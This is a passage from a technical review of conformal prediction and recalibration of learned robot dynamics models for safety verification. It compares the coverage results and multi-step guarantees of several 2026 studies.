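| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Under the strongest change, the unweighted sets missed almost half of the outcomes, although the world model was the same. Weighting restored coverage. Capping the weights, a common way to stabilize such estimates, raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but reduced coverage by about seven percentage points, because the capped weights correspond to a different mix of cases.

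The test favored the method. No new policy ran on the arm, and the calibration and test samples came from the same 192 transitions. The classifier had to learn only how the weights depend on one quantity, in a form that suited it exactly, whereas a real change of policy would alter many features at once.

Even perfect weights would not make rare harm easier to measure. With an effective sample size of 73 and no observed harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 4% on the rate of harm. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time. Over a whole run, the weights multiply. If the old policy chose a route at random at each step, a run of five consecutive steps on route A would have a weight of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and only one in 3.2 million of the old five-step runs would follow that path.

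### Local corrections of a dynamics model

Some uncertainty depends on visible features of the surroundings, such as ice on a road. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) use camera images to help correct a model that predicts a robot's next position and velocity as a normal distribution. A decision tree groups the calibration cases by velocity, action and a summary of the camera image. In each group, the method multiplies the predicted covariance by a factor chosen so that the 90% ellipse contains at least 90% of outcomes.

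For example, if the model were right, 90% of the squared standardized errors in four dimensions would be below 7.8. If the 90% point in one group is 31.1 instead, the variances are multiplied by 4 and the standard deviations double. The correction resembles EMOS with a fixed mean and a rescaled variance, but it uses conformal prediction to set the factor, which guarantees coverage within each group.

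Marques and Berenson tested it on a simulated robot that moves across a floor with slippery areas. The model ignores the slipperiness. These are the ranges of coverage over four maps, with a target of 90%:

| Correction | Ordinary floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% |
| One factor for all cases | 100% | 62–72% |
| Separate factors by group | 90–91% | 91–94% |

A single factor produced regions 40 to 53 times larger than necessary on the ordinary floor but too small on the slippery one. The separate factors came close to the target on both, even though the calibration data came only from the other three maps. Those maps had the same two kinds of floor, so the result shows that the method can handle a new layout but leaves its performance on a new surface untested.

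The corrected model is still a normal distribution, which is convenient for a verifier, but the guarantee covers only the 90% ellipse. Probabilities farther out depend on the assumption of normality, which failed for the four-legged robot. The guarantee also covers only one step, because after that the planner has to predict what the camera will see. Marques and Berenson make no claim about safety over several steps.

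### Conformal sets inside a robust planner

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, do make a claim about several steps. Their world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how this state changes with the robot's actions. The planner then works as follows:

1. From calibration data, find an ellipsoid that contains the model's one-step error with probability at least 1 − δ/T, where T is the number of steps in the plan.
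2. Compute a tube that contains every state the robot could reach if all the errors stay inside their ellipsoids, allowing for feedback that corrects deviations along the way.
3. Choose a plan whose entire tube a learned classifier considers safe.

Each error falls outside its ellipsoid with probability at most δ/T, so the probability that at least one of the T errors does so is at most δ. The robot therefore stays in the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

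Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with 35 random combinations of start and goal for each. The comparison is with a similar planner that enforces the same safety constraint but ignores model error:

| Task | Safe runs with error sets | Safe runs without error sets |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that must avoid a range of joint angles | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper that must stay below 9 cm | 94% | 25–31% |
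| Two arms that must lift a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69–78% |

Allowing for model error clearly made the second and third tasks safer. It is less clear whether the safety rates confirm the theorem. Nath and colleagues set the permitted miss rate to 0.1 for the arm and the gripper and 0.4 for the rope. If these are values of δ, the theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the tube with 90% probability for the first two tasks and 60% for the rope, over plans of 5 or 10 steps. If they are miss rates per step, they sum to at least 1 over a 10-step plan for the gripper and the rope, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those two tasks.

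The robot also replans at every step, so a run can last much longer than one plan. With δ = 0.1 and T = 10, each error is allowed a 1% chance of leaving its ellipsoid. Over 100 steps these chances add up to 100%, so the same argument gives no guarantee for the run.

The exchangeability assumption is also doubtful. The calibration data came from the same expert demonstrations that trained the world model, so the model's errors on them may be unusually small. The planner also chooses different actions from the experts. Nath and colleagues keep the tube inside a region that contains 90% of the calibration states, which limits the mismatch but cannot rule it out. The theorem covers only the tube, so a bound on actual violations would also have to account for errors by the classifier that labels states as safe.

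Another difficulty with planning for the worst case in a learned latent space is that the set of possible futures may include physically impossible states. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, illustrate this with a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses. Turning right to avoid an obstacle is risky because the car may turn left into it, while driving straight past it is safe because there is no steering to reverse. But if the set is too broad, it includes the car swerving without being steered, which makes driving straight look dangerous too.

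Seo and Bajcsy consider only distributions of the next state that are close to the model's prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and exclude states unlike the training data. They use conformal prediction to set how close the distributions must be. In experiments with a real Franka arm, planning for the worst case among these distributions reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% when a safety filter overrode dangerous actions. It also raised the success rate from 35% to 70% when the robot chose among actions proposed by an existing policy.

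### Corrected distributions or conformal sets

Recalibrated distributions and conformal sets suit different uses. A recalibrated distribution gives every event a probability, so the shop's planner can weigh spoilage against unmet demand, and a verifier can add up the chances of different collisions. A conformal set has a coverage guarantee that holds with finite data, but only at one chosen level. It doesn't show how likely outcomes outside the set are to be harmful, so a verifier has to treat all of them as potentially harmful.

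Sets therefore need a lot of calibration data when the risk to be certified is small. To certify a risk of at most 2% over 100 steps, the warehouse robot would need sets that miss at most 0.02% of the time at each step. This takes at least 4,999 calibration errors, and with exactly that many, the largest error alone determines the size of the set. If the policy changes, Mittal and Gupta's weights could in principle adjust either a corrected distribution or a conformal set.

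None of these studies compared a verified bound on the probability of harm with the failures that followed. Nath and colleagues came closest by reporting both a theorem and a safety rate, but 35 runs per task are too few for a firm comparison. With no failures in 35 runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 8%. For the gripper, which failed twice, the limit is about 17%, so its result is compatible with the guaranteed 90% safety rate but does not confirm it.

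A bound of 2% per run would be practical to test, since 149 runs without harm would confirm it with 95% confidence. The test would need several hundred runs if it allowed for a few failures, so that a safe enough robot would be likely to pass. The runs would have to use the policy that the planner chose with the corrected model.
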